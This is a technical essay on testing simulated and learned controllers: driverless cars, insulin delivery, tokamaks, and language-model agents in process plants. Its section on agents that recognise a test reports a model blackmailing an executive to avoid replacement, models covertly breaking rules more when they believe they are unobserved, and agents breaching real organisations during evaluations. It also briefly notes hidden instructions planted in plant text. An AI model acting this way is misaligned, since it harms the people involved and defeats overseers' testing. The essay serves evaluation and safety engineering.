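*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate the crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system drove in a simulated copy of Mcity, a University of Michigan test track with roundabouts and signalised junctions. The surrounding vehicles had learned from data how people drive, and some were then trained to make dangerous manoeuvres more often. The importance-sampling weights corrected the crash count for these extra manoeuvres.

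Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers in Michigan. The test also exposed previously unknown faults, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

Liu and colleagues describe the gain in speed only as "orders of magnitude". The gain matters little for a driver that crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, because plain sampling would produce 100 crashes, enough for a 10% standard error, in about 33,000 simulated miles. At the human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles, plain sampling would need about 33 million miles. The method is therefore most useful for drivers that rarely crash, whose crash rates are also harder to check by other means.

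In the ordinary simulated traffic, without the dangerous manoeuvres, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The mix of crash types was also similar. This supports the traffic model, but it does not test the weights that convert Autoware's crashes in dangerous traffic into a rate for ordinary traffic. The weights could be tested by driving Autoware through the ordinary simulated traffic and comparing its crash rate there with the weighted estimate. This would take little simulation because Autoware crashes often.

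*TeraSim* (2025) describes an earlier test on the same simulation platform, in which Autoware.Universe had 4.16 crashes per thousand miles across about 6,000 simulated episodes that took 936 hours to run. The paper puts this at about 2,000 times the human rate, twice the ratio in the later test. Much of the difference comes from the human rate used, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier test and 3.00 in the later one. With the later rate, the earlier ratio would have been about 1,400. The earlier test also excluded crashes caused by perception errors, because it gave the planning software the true positions of surrounding objects.

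### Failures per hour and per mile

Running the real system instead of simulating it would take too long to show that failures are very rare. Under the 3/n rule, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours. That would take 340,000 years with one machine running day and night, or 34 years with 10,000 machines.

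In 2016, the research organisation RAND estimated that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show that their fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

RAND's calculation is less discouraging for companies that run driverless taxis, because their fleets collect miles while carrying passengers. But even if a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its fatality rate is 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate, so this record can't establish that the fleet is as safe as human drivers. The same distance is enough to compare crashes of all kinds. At the Michigan rate, human drivers would have about 300, so a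 fleet with 150 would clearly be doing better, provided that it drove on similar roads and counted crashes in the same way.

Fewer minor crashes suggest fewer deaths but don't prove it, because a fleet could avoid almost all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault at high speed. The miles also come from many software versions, and the newest may have driven only a small share of them. Mileage doesn't help before the system is released to the public. At that stage, the safety claim has to rest mostly on simulation, track tests and design analysis. After release, service data can show whether the predicted rates were right.

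### When a search finds nothing

The 3/n rule doesn't apply when a falsification tool uses up its budget without finding a failure. The rule needs runs drawn at random from the conditions of use, but an optimiser selected these runs. The tool may have run all 1,500 simulations near one promising scenario while the failure was somewhere else.

The rule of three applies to random search, but only for the input distribution that was sampled. For the ARCH requirement that the last gap keep returning to at least 8, 15,000 random simulations found no failure, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.02% of uniformly random inputs break it. CRLFal doesn't sample inputs uniformly, so its finding failures in eight of ten trials is consistent with this bound. Real drivers don't press the pedals uniformly at random either, so we can infer little from the bound about the failure rate on the road.

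Part-X, an option in the competition entry Ψ-TaLiRo, searches for failures and also tries to bound how common they are. It divides the input space into regions and estimates what share of the whole space fails, with 95% bounds. For the same gap requirement, it found no failure and gave an upper bound of zero, although failures exist. For two other requirements with fixed-format inputs, it found failures in all ten trials and still gave an upper bound of zero. Its bounds come from a statistical model fitted to the simulated points, and such a model can smooth over a narrow failing region. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse these figures in depth.

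A search that finds no failures is better evidence if it used several different optimisers, and if the same search with the same budget can find faults that engineers have planted. It also helps to know how much of the operating domain the tests covered, which testers measure in several ways.

The simplest method is to list the types of situation and check that each has a test. Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills, such as turning left across traffic, whose crash types made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the local county. For the cut-in test, they used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to find realistic combinations of distance and relative speed, and graded these by how hard the car would have to brake. They then chose 36 cases, with more from the riskier grades, and ran each three times. The Autoware driving system passed all 36, but it failed at least one case in 8 of the other 13 skills.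 It also overreacted in 81% of the cut-in cases, which a count of collisions doesn't show.

Testers can also measure coverage by dividing each variable into ranges and counting the combinations tested. Six variables with ten ranges each give a million combinations, so testers often settle for covering every pair of ranges from two different variables, which takes at least 100 tests. This can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once or depends on a variable the tester left out.

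Coverage can also mean the share of known dangerous scenarios that a search finds. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tested the driving system Baidu Apollo in scenarios reconstructed from real crashes in China. Its search algorithm found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios overall and 97% of those that ended in a crash, substantially more than random testing did. This is a good way to compare search algorithms, but it needs a reference set of known dangerous scenarios, which nobody has for a new controller in an open operating domain.

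## When can a simulation result be believed?

A failure rate estimated in simulation applies to the real plant only if the simulated plant behaves like it in the situations tested. Engineers check this by gradually replacing simulated parts with real ones and testing at each stage.

### From a plant model to live use

| Stage | What becomes real | Errors this stage can be the first to reveal |
|---|---|---|
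| Plant model | Nothing yet: the control algorithm runs against equations | Unstable control, missing cases |
| Software-in-the-loop | The program code | Coding mistakes, rounding, mixed-up units |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control computer and its connections | Latency, overloaded processors, lost messages |
| Closed track or test rig | The plant, its sensors and its actuators | Sensor artefacts, actuator wear, contact forces |
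| Limited live use | The surroundings | Unplanned behaviour by people, unusual mixes of weather and traffic |

Latency can make a good controller unstable. Suppose a cruise controller corrects 1.2 times the deviation x from the intended gap, so that x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2x(k). In the plant model, a deviation of 1 metre shrinks to 20 centimetres after one step and 4 centimetres after two. If the real computer delivers each command one control period late, the equation becomes x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2x(k−1), and the deviation oscillates with growing amplitude. It exceeds 2 metres at the ninth step, less than a second after it began. A controller that corrects only half the deviation remains stable with the same delay, but both controllers would pass a test on a plant model that omits the delay.

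Simulators reproduce only the sensor artefacts that somebody has modelled, such as a radar echo from a guard rail. Some simulations leave these artefacts out on purpose. For example, the virtual testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception. Such a simulation can test how the car reacts to a pedestrian, but not whether its camera would detect the pedestrian.

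Contact is hard to simulate because a small error in the simulated friction can change whether, for example, a peg pushed by a robot arm slides into a hole or jams. Wear is hard to test even on a physical rig. A rig with a new valve won't show what happens when the valve starts to stick, so engineers have to fit worn parts or run the rig for months.

Live use often begins with the controller computing commands that are not carried out, while a human or an older controller runs the plant. This is safe, but it is an open-loop test, so it would not reveal the drift that Gao and colleagues found in driving models.

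### Comparing a simulator with the real plant

No simulator is valid for everything, so validation starts from its intended use. A simulator of cruise control on dry motorways may be good enough for checking the gap and useless for checking how the car behaves on ice. The engineer then:

1. states which requirement the simulator will help to judge, under what conditions and how accurately;
2. runs a set of scenarios on the real plant and repeats them in the simulator, with the same starting states and outside events;
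3. compares both the trajectories and the outcomes;
4. states the range of conditions in which they agree;
5. subtracts the remaining error from the simulated safety margin.

The real runs must be new. If the engineer used them to tune the simulator's brakes, good agreement on those runs shows only that the tuning worked.

Comparing only outcomes can mislead, because two errors may cancel. A simulator with brakes that are too strong and a radar that responds too late could give the right gap at 20 metres per second and the wrong one at 30. Comparing the trajectories would expose both errors, but outcomes still need checking, since a difference of 10 centimetres doesn't matter in the middle of a lane but can determine whether two cars touch. Feeding the recorded commands into the simulator also helps, because it tests the plant model without the controller's corrections, which may otherwise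 hide the model's errors.

For automated driving, IAMTS's *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* describes a four-step process for checking simulations against physical baselines. Sensor models also need their own evidence, and TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) recommends that developers demonstrate a sensor model's credibility within the simulator that uses it. A camera model that works well in one simulator therefore needs new evidence in another.

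### A worked example with 19 paired runs

An engineer draws 19 scenarios at random from the planned conditions, drives them on a track and simulates the same 19. For each scenario, the gap is the smallest simulated margin minus the smallest measured one, so a positive gap means the simulation overstated the margin. The largest of the 19 gaps is 1.5 metres.

If we add one more run and the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest gap. So with probability at least 95%, the simulator overstates the new run's margin by no more than 1.5 metres. Subtracting 1.5 metres from a simulated margin of 4 metres leaves 2.5 metres, and the car still passes. A simulated margin of 1 metre becomes −0.5 metres, which is too little to pass the car but doesn't prove that it would fail.

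This argument needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, which is why it works with so few runs. But the 95% applies only to one further run, averaged over all the sets of 19 that the engineer might have drawn. The chance that the error stays within 1.5 metres in all of the next 100 runs is only 19/119, or 16%. There is also a 14% chance (0.9^19) that the limit from this particular set covers less than 90% of future runs. To be 95% confident of covering at least 95% of them, the engineer needs 59 pairs.

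With n pairs, the probability for the next run is n/(n+1), so reaching 99.9% takes 999 pairs. Reducing the remaining probability to one in a million would take about a million physical runs, which simulation was meant to avoid. For rare failures, engineers therefore have to rely partly on knowing why the simulator is accurate.

The guarantee holds only under the sampled conditions because it assumes that a new run's gap is equally likely to take any rank among the sampled gaps. If all 19 runs were on dry roads, there is no reason to expect this of a run on a wet road. Suppose the real brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, while the simulator uses 6 for both. From 30 metres per second, the car needs 75 metres to stop on the dry road and 112.5 on the wet one, so the simulator underestimates the wet-road stopping distance by 37.5 metres.

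The guarantee also fails when a falsification tool picks the scenarios, because it picks them for their low simulated margins, so they are not exchangeable with the engineer's random 19. It fails again when the controller changes, because a new version may brake later and harder, in conditions where the tyre model is worse. Training the controller in the simulator adds to this problem, because it rewards any behaviour that scores well there, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's mistakes. The engineer should therefore make the pairs with the finished controller.

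### What the 2026 UN rules ask for

The first global rules for fully automated driving require manufacturers to justify their simulators. A UN forum approved them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Published summaries of the text describe these steps:

1. The manufacturer describes its simulation toolchain (the simulator, its models and the software around them), including where it applies, its limitations, its assumptions and its sources of uncertainty.
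2. It documents the qualifications of the people who work with the toolchain.
3. It estimates the numerical error, which arises because a computer calculates motion in small steps.
4. It reviews the validation tests and explains any discrepancies between simulated and real results.
5. The authority judges whether the test environments suit the safety claims, and may require demonstrations, audits or more tests.
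6. Assessors check that simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough of the operating domain.

*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, London, describes the technical documentation, and the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, covers the authority's powers. Both describe the draft regulation. A late proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would add a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain separately. The combined check comes from the adopted regulation, quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in how much work this is thought to require.

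The rules do not state how accurate a simulator must be. London explains that its quality must be proportionate to the risk, and suspects that the drafters avoided a threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how the user configures the simulator. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objected that the draft was too prescriptive about staff qualifications and lacked a clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The second objection is more serious. In the worked example, the manufacturer would have to explain the 1.5-metre gap, but these summaries give no number for how large a gap is acceptable or how much to subtract from a simulated margin.

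Regulators have not settled this for other vehicle rules either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* records a May 2026 workshop on extending simulated tests to those rules. Most participants wanted to start from the automated driving text. Uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels were among the matters still to be agreed.

The UN forum could adopt a guidance document in March 2027 to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft explains how to assess a simulator's credibility and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no new obligations. One proposed passage would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, provided the tests stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. GlobalAutoRegs says these tests may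 be inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. A simulator that the manufacturer validated only inside the domain would not qualify for the tests outside it.

Learned controllers may need more than this. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether driving systems built from a single AI model need separate requirements, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists poor reproducibility as a concern. If the same system drives differently each time, the difference between one simulated run and one real run reflects both the simulator's error and the controller's own variation, so the engineer has to repeat both runs.

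### A simulator that replaced animal trials

Medicine has an early example of a regulator accepting simulation for a specific purpose. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In closed-loop insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm computes a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so developers used to test the algorithms on animals first.

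*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted in place of animal trials. It contains 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), whose parameters span the variation observed in real patients. It also simulates the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the limits of two insulin pumps, so it tests an algorithm against faulty readings as well as differences between patients.

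Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues (2010), in *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, designed a controller entirely in simulation in less than six months, then tested it on 20 adults in hospital. Episodes of low blood sugar at night fell from 23 under the patients' usual dosing to 5 under the controller. This is encouraging, but a trial of 20 people for one night each is too small to confirm that dangerous overdoses are rare.

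The acceptance covered only the step before human trials, in which doctors would watch every patient. The simulator initially had gaps, including the lack of a model of the body's hormonal defence against low blood sugar, which *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) added. The first version was good enough for deciding whether an algorithm could go on to a supervised trial, but its results would have been weak evidence for letting patients use the algorithm overnight at home.

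### A learned controller on a fusion machine

*Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place with magnetic fields. The network then sent commands to the 19 magnetic coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne 10,000 times a second, with no further training on the real machine.

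Training prepared the network for differences between simulation and reality. The simulator included delays, sensor noise and the behaviour of the coils' power supplies. It also varied the plasma properties that were not known exactly, so the network could not rely on one set of values. When the network entered regions where the physics model was known to be poor, the training penalised it or ended the run. This keeps the controller inside the region where the simulator is valid, so the simulator does not have to be valid everywhere.

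In one demonstration on a real tokamak, the typical error was 0.6% of the target for plasma current and under a centimetre for plasma shape. *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes later work on the remaining weaknesses, including a lasting bias in the current. The changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, and new experiments on the TCV tokamak supported the simulated results.

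Some plasma behaviour has no fast and reliable physics model. In *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues trained a model on past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict an instability that can end the experiment. They trained a controller against that model and ran it on the tokamak. A simulator learned from data can be trusted only under conditions close to those in the data, so a controller that finds a new way to run the plasma may reach conditions where the predictions no longer hold.

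These experiments show that a network can be transferred directly from a good simulator to a fast, unstable plant. They provide little evidence about how often it would fail, because a TCV experiment lasts at most a few seconds and the papers report a limited number of them. TCV is a good place to test such controllers because losing control there usually ruins only the experiment.

### Agents that recognise a test

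A language-model agent can behave differently in a simulator than in a real plant, even when the simulated physics is perfect. It could infer that it is being tested from a tank called "Tank A", an alarm log that goes back only a minute or an implausibly neat emergency, and it may then follow the rules more carefully than it would in real use.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the transcripts showed an agent using tools, as an agent supervising a plant does.

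A model may behave very differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 read company emails and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since the model may have written whatever fitted a choice it was already likely to make.

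Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) give better causal evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They altered statements about being tested in the models' written reasoning. Models covertly broke rules less often when their reasoning included a statement that they were being tested, and more often when it included a statement that they were not.

By early 2026, signs that a model could tell it was being tested were limiting what testers could conclude. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But because the model so often wrote that it was being tested, Apollo expected to learn little without substantial new experiments and gave no formal assessment.

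None of these tests involved a physical plant, so the size of the effect on plant supervisors is unknown, but it could matter a great deal. Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe command in 0.1% of runs that it treats as possible tests and in 2% of other runs. If it treats 80% of simulated runs as possible tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%. If it never does so in a real plant, the rate there is 2%, about four times as high. More simulated runs would make the 0.48% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 2%.

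An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real plant as a simulation, in which case it may try things it would otherwise avoid. Misconfigured tests have already let agents act on real systems. For example, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that the company disclosed in July 2026.

Testers can make simulated trials harder for the agent to recognise by copying the real plant's tag names, alarm history, message delays and operators' writing style. They can have a model sort simulated transcripts from real ones, and keep improving the simulation until the model does little better than guessing. Counting how often the agent mentions a test is a weaker check, because an agent can suspect one without mentioning it.

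A tester can measure the effect directly by giving the agent the same situation in the simulator and on the plant and comparing its proposals. But a rig with engineers standing around it may also look like a test to the agent, which would then behave equally well in both runs. At least some of the physical runs therefore have to come from ordinary operation, with a person or an independent checker approving each command before it reaches the plant.

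## How are language-model agents tested before they act on a plant?

How much testing an agent needs depends on what it may do to the plant. Engineers have tried language models in three roles.

| Role of the model | Example | What needs the most testing |
|---|---|---|
| It issues commands directly | It sets the power of a heater | The whole loop, as with any learned controller |
| It proposes actions that other software checks | It suggests a lower feed rate after a fault | The checking software, and what happens when it rejects every proposal |
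| It writes rules in advance, which ordinary code enforces | It turns "never move the arm while the gate is open" into a formula | The rules, before the plant starts |

Rules written in advance are the easiest to test, because they stay the same while the plant runs. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a module that translates everyday-language safety rules into temporal-logic formulas. When a language-model agent controls a robot, the module removes any action that would break a formula. The system kept strictly to its constraints in a simulated household and on a real robot. A more recent prototype for robots that work near people keeps the language model out of the live loop. The model turns written safety regulations into conditions that a program can check, and two small computers then run the sensing, checking and control in parallel.

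The translation can still be wrong, as with the cruise control formula that allowed acceleration when the gap was too small. But engineers can find such a mistake by checking the formula against a few recorded runs that people have labelled as safe or unsafe, and they don't have to repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

### One fault recovery, step by step

Researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have published the most detailed series of experiments on the second role, in which the model proposes and other software checks. In one of their simulated cases, from *From Detection to Action*, deposits build up on a reactor's cooling jacket. The cooling valve opens as far as it can, but the temperature keeps rising. The pipeline then works as follows:

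1. A monitoring program without a language model compares the measurements with their normal ranges and identifies the fault.
2. A planning agent, which is a language model, receives an extract from a database of the plant's equipment, permitted states and limits. It proposes a path through permitted states from the faulty state to an operating one.
3. An action agent, also a language model, turns the path into commands. For the reactor, these are new targets for temperature, liquid level and inlet flow.
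4. A simulation of the plant, called a digital twin, starts from the current state with the fault present and tries the commands.
5. A validator, made of ordinary code, checks the simulated run against the interlocks, the recovery time and the limits on how the actuators may move.
6. A rejected plan goes back to the agents with the failed check named, and the safety system takes over if no plan passes in time.

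In the reactor case, the validator accepted a plan that reduced the inlet flow. With less material entering, the reaction gave off less heat, which the weakened cooling could remove, but the reactor also made less product.

The checks have become stricter over time. In the heater experiment in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, published a year earlier, the validators were language-model agents, one of which relayed the result from a software tool. A model can misreport such a result, so moving the decision into ordinary code removed one source of error.

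### What the experiments found

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* first tested planning alone. It gave each model randomly generated state machines (lists of states and the permitted moves between them) with 4 to 25 states, and asked for a path from a fault state to normal operation, with up to five retries. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid path every time, in under 5 seconds on average. Llama 3.2, a small model run on a local computer, found one for only 30% of the largest machines and took 37 seconds on average. Many of the retries proposed a path that had already failed.

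The perfect scores warrant some caution. For the smallest machines, the paper reports that a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's first paths were invalid, yet that it needed no retries and solved every machine. These results cannot all be true. A textbook search algorithm would also find the shortest path through 25 states every time, almost instantly. The test therefore shows that a model can follow a plant's rules, but not that this job requires a model.

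The same paper contains the group's only test on real equipment. The language model set the power of two small laboratory heaters to hold an average temperature while a fan cooled one of them, so this was close to direct control. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, about a third larger than the 0.76 degrees of a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry. In the digital twin, its error was 0.62 degrees, about three times the PID controller's 0.21. The paper calls the performance similar despite these differences. It reports one figure per configuration and no measure of variation between repeated runs.

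In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) simulated a mixing plant with a clogged pipe. The agent had to take 15 correct actions to complete the process, including raising a pump's power to overcome the clog. GPT-4o got all 15 right with one retry when given a plain-text description of the plant, but got 12 right with six retries when given the plant's simulation code instead. All three misses concerned the pump, which was the remedy for the fault. GPT-4o-mini got 12 or 13 right, with 6 to 10 retries. Gill and colleagues set the temperature to zero instead of repeating the runs, although a hosted model's output can still vary at that setting.

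The 2026 study repeated its runs ten times for each fault. It used a new simulation of the mixing plant and a simulated reactor.

| Simulated plant | Model | Successful runs | Retries | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant, 5 faults | GPT-4.1-mini | 50 of 50 | None | 33 s |
| Mixing plant, 5 faults | GPT-4o-mini | 41 of 50 | In some runs for every fault | 41 s |
| Reactor, 3 faults | GPT-4.1-mini | 28 of 30 | About 2 per run when the cooling valve stuck | 52 s |
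| Reactor, 3 faults | GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 30 | Often all 5 allowed when the cooling valve stuck | 43 s |

The paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing plant, apparently because it adds ten runs without a fault. A failure in the reactor tests means that the agents ran out of retries and a fixed fallback took over. It doesn't imply an accident.

Retries corrected slips but not misunderstandings. With the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs after about two retries each. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs on the first attempt, and retries fixed none of the others. *From Detection to Action* draws the same distinction and warns that a model without reliable information about where the fault is may keep proposing plausible actions that don't apply.

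*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) gives the model less authority. The model only observes the plant and proposes actions, while conventional software verifies and executes them. The verifier uses the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of how its equipment connects. It checks that the named device exists, that the system can operate it, and that the proposal fits the position the device takes when it fails. It also checks what would happen downstream. Three of the five test scenarios came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used since 1993. Across 50 runs, the models proposed unsafe actions 10% to 70% of the time, depending on the scenario, and the verifier caught every invalid proposal of the kinds it covers. It also had no misses on 43 proposals written to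 test it.

Yang's robot and the two heaters are the only real equipment in these studies, and neither resembles a chemical plant. The process-plant studies that name their language models used small or older ones. Current models would probably plan better, but they would not make the simulated plants more realistic.

### Thirty control periods

Suppose a call to a language model takes 3 seconds and the control period is 0.1 seconds. The plant then goes through 30 control periods before the answer arrives. A car at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time. If it needs another 75 metres to brake, it can stop in time only if the obstacle is at least 165 metres away when the call starts.

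The same 3 seconds hardly matter in a large tank that takes an hour to warm by a few degrees. The acceptable delay depends on how long the plant can go without a new decision before it reaches a limit. The time budget has to cover the whole recovery, not just one call. In the 2026 study, a single call took 2 to 3 seconds, but a whole recovery took 33 to 52 seconds on average, more than ten times as long, because the pipeline also had to look up plant data, simulate, check and sometimes try again.

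Suppose a reactor is 10 degrees below its limit and warming by 0.1 degrees per second, so it will reach the limit in 100 seconds. The fallback needs 40 seconds to stop the rise, which leaves the agents 60. Six attempts at 8 seconds each take 48 seconds, which is within the limit. But if one of the six takes 25 seconds because the provider's server is busy, the total is 65 seconds and the fallback starts too late. A timer outside the language model therefore has to hand control to the fallback at 60 seconds, even if the agents are about to produce a good plan.

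Such delays occurred in the heater experiment, where decisions on the real equipment took between 11 and 73 seconds. The average was 34 seconds, but under the instructions each heater setting was supposed to last 30 seconds, so a typical answer arrived after the period it was meant for. In the digital twin the average was 12 seconds. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the real heaters changing temperature while the model was working, so that each retry started from different readings. They had built the twin to pause during planning, which made the tests repeatable but removed a problem that a real plant would have.

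While the language model works, a conventional controller has to keep controlling the plant, as in the pipelines that Du and Chan surveyed. In the simulated reactor, three PID controllers kept regulating temperature, level and flow, and the agents only changed the controllers' targets. In a car, a language model could likewise increase the cruise controller's target following distance when rain is forecast. The last approved targets must be safe to keep for as long as the model might take to respond, even if it never does. A plan that arrives late must also be rechecked against the plant's current state.

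Vyas and colleagues consider a language model the wrong tool for fault recovery when the plant needs a reaction within milliseconds, when a set of rules already covers the problem, or when the possible faults are few enough for conventional software to handle.

### What the security agencies advise

Government agencies have taken a cautious position. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from the US and six other countries, published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard description of the layers in an industrial site.

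| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
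| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows |

According to the guidance, language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and doesn't forbid their use at lower levels. But the guidance warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods.

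CISA and its partners also recommend testing in stages. Operators should begin on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick changes, and then move to more realistic systems that are not in production, including hardware-in-the-loop. They should continue testing in the live plant only after enough testing on these systems. They should also limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and set thresholds for returning the plant to conventional automation, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. The guidance gives no numbers for these thresholds, so a plant's engineers would have to justify any they chose, such as switching the agents off after the validator has rejected three plans in a row.

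### Does the research answer the agencies' concerns?

The researchers agree with much of this. Vyas and colleagues consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers because the models' output varies and they may invent components or ignore limits. Vyas and colleagues argue for a constrained supervisory role in which the model can never execute an action itself. Conventional recovery software handles the faults its designers foresaw, whereas a language model can read procedures, alarm texts and equipment descriptions, so it might find a way to recover from a fault nobody foresaw. It can also explain its proposal to an operator in ordinary language.

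For safety decisions, this design is close to what the agencies want, because the validator and the safety system determine what the plant may do. The results also support the design. GPT-4o-mini often proposed bad plans for the stuck valve, and the simulated reactor switched to a fallback instead of following them.

The evidence is much weaker on unforeseen faults, which are the main reason to use a language model. In the 2026 study, the researchers had modelled every fault in advance and told the agents which one had occurred. They acknowledge that a digital twin can't check a plan against a fault it doesn't contain. In the mixing plant, the right response is to use the bypass pump for four of the faults and keep the main pump for the fifth, a faulty sensor. An engineer could write that rule in two lines, but the study compared two language models with each other and not with such a rule,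 so we can't tell whether they added anything. A fairer test would use faults that are missing from the planners' database and chosen by a different team.

The experiments also had no human in the loop, so the pipeline applied each plan once the validator accepted it. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can grow before operators notice them, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Asking an operator to approve each plan would address part of this, but it would add time to a process that already takes most of a minute. An operator who has approved many good plans may also stop reading them carefully.

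Security is also an open question. The guidance's preferred designs send data out of the plant's network and give the AI system no permanent inbound access, but an agent that changes temperature targets needs inbound access. Vyas and colleagues recognise that someone could hide instructions in the plant text that the model reads. Their defences are a clear boundary between the business and plant networks and the validator, but none of these experiments included an attack on the pipeline to test whether those defences are enough.

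### Testing the validator

If the validator accepts a dangerous plan, nothing else in the pipeline will stop it before it reaches the plant. Only the interlocks and the safety system may then prevent harm. Testers therefore need to know how often the validator accepts a dangerous plan.

Retries make it more likely that the validator will accept an unsafe plan. Suppose 70% of a model's proposals are unsafe, and the validator misses 5% of the unsafe ones and accepts every safe one. On a single attempt, an unsafe plan gets through 3.5% of the time. With up to five retries, and no improvement in the model's proposals, the figure rises to 9.5%, because each rejection gives the model another chance to produce an unsafe plan that the validator accepts. In practice, feedback helps the model, since it may include which limit the plan broke and by how much. But if the feedback shows that a plan was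 2 degrees over the limit, the model may propose one that is only just under it, where a small error in the digital twin matters most.

Testers can measure a validator's misses by giving it plans that are known to be bad. Schall's 43 proposals are a good start. But even if all of them had been bad and drawn at random from the mistakes that models make, 43 catches without a miss would only show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 6.7%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299. The test set should include plans that are barely unsafe, since a validator that catches an absurd command may still miss a temperature half a degree too high. It should also include good plans, because a validator that rejects everything would catch every bad plan but send every fault to the fallback.

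The 100% detection rate in Schall's study applies only to errors that the verifier's rules describe. A command can name a real valve, violate no listed prohibition and still overheat the reactor ten minutes later. Vyas and colleagues explain that symbolic checks, which compare a plan with the plant's listed states and equipment, take almost no time and catch every violation of a written rule, but only a simulation predicts the plan's effect over time. A plant whose operating mode and temperature targets both change needs symbolic checks and simulation.

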